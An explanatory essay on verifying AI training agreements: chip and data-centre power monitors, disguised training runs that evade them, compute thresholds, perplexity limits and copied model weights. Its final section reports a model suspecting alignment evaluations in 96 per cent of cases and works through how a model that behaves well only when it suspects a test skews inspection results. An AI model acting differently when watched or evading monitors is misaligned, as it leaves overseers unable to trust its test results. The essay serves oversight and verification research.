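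Inspectors can test whether a quiet monitor still works by running training they know to be prohibited. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of undisguised training, while the quiet one in the table flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have revealed the fault.

But a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss disguised training. After the 18 windows of training had contaminated the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training but missed the disguised run. Inspectors therefore need examples of prohibited work to check the model, though not to fit it, and some of those examples have to resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might.

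### What an alarm means

An alarm from the one-class model means that the work is undeclared, not that the operator has broken a rule on training. In Kimpson's tests, disguised training, undisguised training and computing unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score did not make training more likely. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that did all the calculations for training but discarded every update, so no model improved.

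Kimpson likens such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but may have an innocent cause. For example, a developer might install faster inference software that changes its pattern of power use. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors would examine the new code and, if the work was permitted, add a recording of it to the reference. The developer might still have breached the agreement if it required notice of such changes, even though it had not trained anything.

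This kind of monitoring has a poor record in computer security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect break-ins from unusual network traffic, despite years of research. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, and analysts lose time on every false alarm. Machine learning is also better at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. The underlying difficulty is that nobody can list everything honest users might do.

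Kimpson argues that an agreement can make the list of normal work finite. If operators must declare every kind of work, anything else is an anomaly by rule. This handles the legal part of the problem well, since inspectors no longer have to guess what counts as normal. But someone still has to record reference measurements for everything on the list. Kimpson's list had three items, and when prompt reading was missing from the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. A company that serves dozens of models and often updates its software would need a much longer list. Each addition might also give hidden training another permitted pattern to resemble. Kimpson did not test how quickly the recording work or the errors would grow with the list.

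### From one chip to a data centre

If 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or demand much stronger evidence before investigating. Kimpson did not test either approach, or whether one probe could monitor several chips at once.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This gives the building's power use a regular rhythm, which drifts as chips overheat or slow down. The researchers tracked it with a method from sonar that looks for a slowly changing rhythm in the readings.

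The tests compared large training runs with declared inference, each alongside smaller training jobs. When the runs were not disguised, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of them from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second. Under the most effective disguise, up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows escaped detection.

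Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day from one meter. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a running score, as nuclear inspectors do with successive material balances. For each window they estimated *p*, the chance that declared work would produce a reading at least as suspicious, and multiplied the score by:

**e = 1 / (2√p)**

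A window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, and one with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If the operator is honest and the windows are independent, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the score will ever reach 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 as the threshold, the test caught 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day. It would probably never have caught most of the others. In a small experiment, though, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 per cent more computing.

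The meter detects a regular rhythm, but permitted training would produce one too. So can a chip's own power controls, or running a large batch of test questions through a model. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use to protect the electricity grid could hide the rhythm, and inspectors would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

All these figures come from simulated power readings. The researchers based the training pattern on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference pattern themselves and had no real readings to check it against. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false alarm rate will be higher.

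Kimpson's experiment used real readings, but it can't fill this gap because it tested a small model on a single H200 chip. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, is about 2,400 times as large. A single chip doesn't pause to exchange results with others, so its readings lack the pattern that a whole-building meter would be used to detect. In a data centre, that pattern might make training easier to recognise, but the mix of customers, models and software might make declared work harder to recognise. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many real chips with an outside meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

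## How much undeclared AI work would matter

An inspector who finds undeclared work on AI chips, or a gap large enough to hide some, still has to decide whether the amount is serious. A nuclear inspector can compare missing plutonium with the significant quantity of 8 kg, and an auditor can compare an error with the materiality threshold. Governments have not agreed on such a figure for AI.

The 8 kg figure rests largely on physics. The amount of plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction does not change, and everyone agrees that the harm to prevent is a bomb. For AI, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The amount probably differs between abilities such as planning a cyberattack and designing a pathogen, and it falls as developers find better ways to train.

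Part of the answer would also be political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they did not set either number. Each government decided how much doubt it would accept. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon.

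### The lines at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs

Existing laws set compute thresholds, but for a different purpose. The last column of this table shows how long 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold at the speed used earlier, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOPs per second per chip.

| Computing used in training | Source | What it triggers | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
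| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The model counts as a frontier model, and the developer must report on its risks when releasing it | 290 days |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks | 29 days |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A ban | 2.9 days |
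| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs | The same draft | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes to 2.9 days |

Developers may lawfully train above the American and European thresholds if they meet the duties that then apply, so a hidden run would break a duty to report. Under the draft treaty, a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs would be a violation even if declared.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone could already download in 2025. Both exceed the limit, so the treaty would forbid companies to train new models on that scale.

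The American threshold may be too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released this year were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. Such models are not frontier models under SB 53. He also said relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers.

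24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected in October that a draft federal bill with this lower threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. The cost of a run supports his objection, since 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs takes about 7 million chip-hours at the speed above, or $14 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But legislators can exempt start-ups without raising the compute threshold, for example with a revenue test like California's.

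### How better training methods shrink the amount

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a developer needs:

**computing needed = computing needed today / g<sup>t</sup>**

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a basis for estimating *g*. They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on simple tests. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined factor is 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

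Their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, a millionth of the European threshold, and the gain may be larger at the frontier because some methods help little in small runs and a lot in big ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs and by a factor of four at 10<sup>25</sup>.

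Recent data from OpenAI point to a faster pace. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

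To turn these figures into computing, one has to assume how much extra computing lowers the loss when methods stay the same. If a tenfold increase lowers it by 0.1, then:

**equivalent increase in computing = 10<sup>(fall in loss / 0.1)</sup>**

The earlier pace is then equivalent to using 1.7 times as much computing each year, and the later pace to 36 times. The factor of 36 includes larger training runs as well as better methods. If OpenAI also tripled the computing it used, better methods would account for a factor of 12. These results are very sensitive to the first assumption. If a tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.2 instead, the factors of 36 and 12 fall to 6 and 2.

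| Yearly gain from better methods | Computing needed after one year for an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs today | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 12-fold | 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11 months |

The 12-fold pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of ability show no such break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for the discrepancy is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Even a single burst of progress matters to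 an inspector, because the better methods remain available.

The data centre's unexplained gap took nearly a year to add up to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. If methods improve threefold in a year, 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs will then be enough to produce the same ability, and the same gap will add up to that in four months. Inspectors who keep the old limit will be using one that no longer corresponds to the danger they had in mind.

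In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs and that newer methods would cut this to 10<sup>26</sup>, which is still a very large run. His reply is reasonable for now, but two more years of threefold annual gains would bring the figure down to about 10<sup>25</sup>.

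Legislators expected some of this drift. The European Commission can change its threshold as methods improve, and from January 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. To set a new figure, officials need to know how efficient the best methods are, but developers keep those methods secret. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research on better methods. That would slow the drift, but inspectors would have to monitor what researchers work on, which is harder than counting chips and much more intrusive.

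### Perplexity as the unit

OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model has learned instead of how much computing went into it. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text one piece at a time and records the probability, *p*, that the model assigned to each piece that actually came next. For *n* pieces:

**log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n**

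If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four every time, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. A model that gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. More efficient training lowers the perplexity a model reaches with the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit in FLOPs allows better models over time, which a limit in perplexity would not.

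*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity as a shared measure. Under this proposal, developers would agree not to pass a given level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, included the measure in a broader proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

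Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with abilities scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

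| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that immediately, but to catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what the developer had hidden.

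The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour nobody intended. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this but still support the proposal, because developers who had agreed on a first limit could later add limits on further training. They worry more that developers would keep finding better methods without using them, and that progress could jump if someone stole those methods or the limit ended. Companies are hard to compare when each tests on its own text, but they think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

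The objection about reinforcement learning rules out using loss as the only limit. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside auditors work inside the companies to check the numbers.

None of these units can replace FLOPs in a data centre's accounts. Inspectors can measure perplexity only on a model they have access to, but compute accounting is meant to find models that nobody has shown them. Perplexity could still help them update the FLOP limit. Each year they could estimate how much computing the best known methods need to reach an agreed perplexity, and lower the limit to match.

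### A copied model leaves no shortage

A material balance depends on the fact that removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there. Copying a model, however, leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors could confirm every day that the weights are complete and still learn nothing about how many copies exist elsewhere.

Copying a model is also quick. A model with 405 billion parameters, such as Meta's largest Llama 3.1, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send that in 11 minutes. The IAEA allows itself a month to detect missing plutonium because a state needs time to turn it into a weapon, but a copied model is ready to run. Daley writes that if inspectors detect a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they gain information but the detection doesn't serve as a warning.

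Inspectors can address this by looking for the training run instead of the copied file. Copying a model leaves no shortage in the accounts, but training the original uses chip-hours, which do leave a gap. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month, which gives inspectors some time to find it before there is anything to copy. Running the copies also takes chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each running copy of the Llama model would need at least 11 of them, and a thousand copies would need about 11,000.

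This method works against large-scale undeclared use but much less well against a single leaked copy of a model. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, enough to run the Llama model. Developers would have to prevent such leaks with ordinary security, such as a cap on how much data can leave the building. With a cap of one gigabyte an hour, sending the Llama file out would take more than a month.

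### The same chips do permitted and prohibited work

Like AI chips, nuclear material has both peaceful and military uses, but a state can't switch the same plutonium from reactor fuel to a bomb within a day. A data centre can switch from answering customers' queries to a prohibited training run within minutes, and back again before an inspector arrives, so counting its chips shows that they are all there but not how they have been used.

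Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied how two features of a technology affect arms control. In Daley's summary, these are how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the factory around it could expose trade secrets. Governments have limited missiles with the help of satellites, but the treaty against biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, although political disputes also contributed.

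Daley places AI between the two. Large clusters need power lines and cooling, which make them at least as conspicuous as many weapons sites. A government that wanted to hide a frontier training run would have to hide an industrial plant. This is the best reason to think inspectors could find the places they need to watch.

A satellite can find the building but can't distinguish the work inside. For that, inspectors need readings from the chips, and Daley warns that these could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power or which sites do intelligence work. Even a series of summary reports might show how often a company runs experiments. Governments that fear this will release less data, and the remaining doubt will lead others to ask for more access. The dispute may get worse as analysis improves. Daley suggests technical filters that release only the answer to the agreed question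 and let the inspected side check what data left the building, but nobody has shown that such filters would work against a hostile state.

The part of the work that inspectors can see may also shrink. At the same chip speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs takes less than three days on 10,000 chips, or about a month on 1,000. If better methods make runs of that size dangerous, inspectors will have to distinguish them from the everyday work of a medium-sized data centre. Daley adds that some new abilities may need no training run at all, because a model can solve harder problems if it uses more computing power for each answer.

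### A model may recognise a test

Plutonium gives off the same radiation in a laboratory as in storage, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, such as a simulated office that looks fake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The institute also found that recent models are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when a tester asks them to.

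A model may change its behaviour when it suspects a test. Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it suspected a test. If it suspected 96 per cent of tests, it would take the action in only 0.4 per cent of them, so 500 tests would produce about 2 violations instead of 50. Running 5,000 tests would estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. Inspectors can't remove this systematic error by calibration, as they can with a scale, because they don't know how the model would have behaved unobserved.

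Test recognition doesn't affect many of the measurements that matter most for finding undeclared work. A hidden training run uses the same power and chip-hours whether or not the model recognizes a test, so it leaves the same gap in the accounts. Test recognition could mainly make the ability scores and monitoring tests that Kaplan wants to add to perplexity less reliable.

For those, testers can make the test more like real work by replaying real customers' requests, or can give the model extra training to bring out abilities it has not shown. Both methods are better for assessing the model's abilities than its intentions, because ordinary requests seldom offer a chance to do serious harm, and the model may notice if testers have to stage one.
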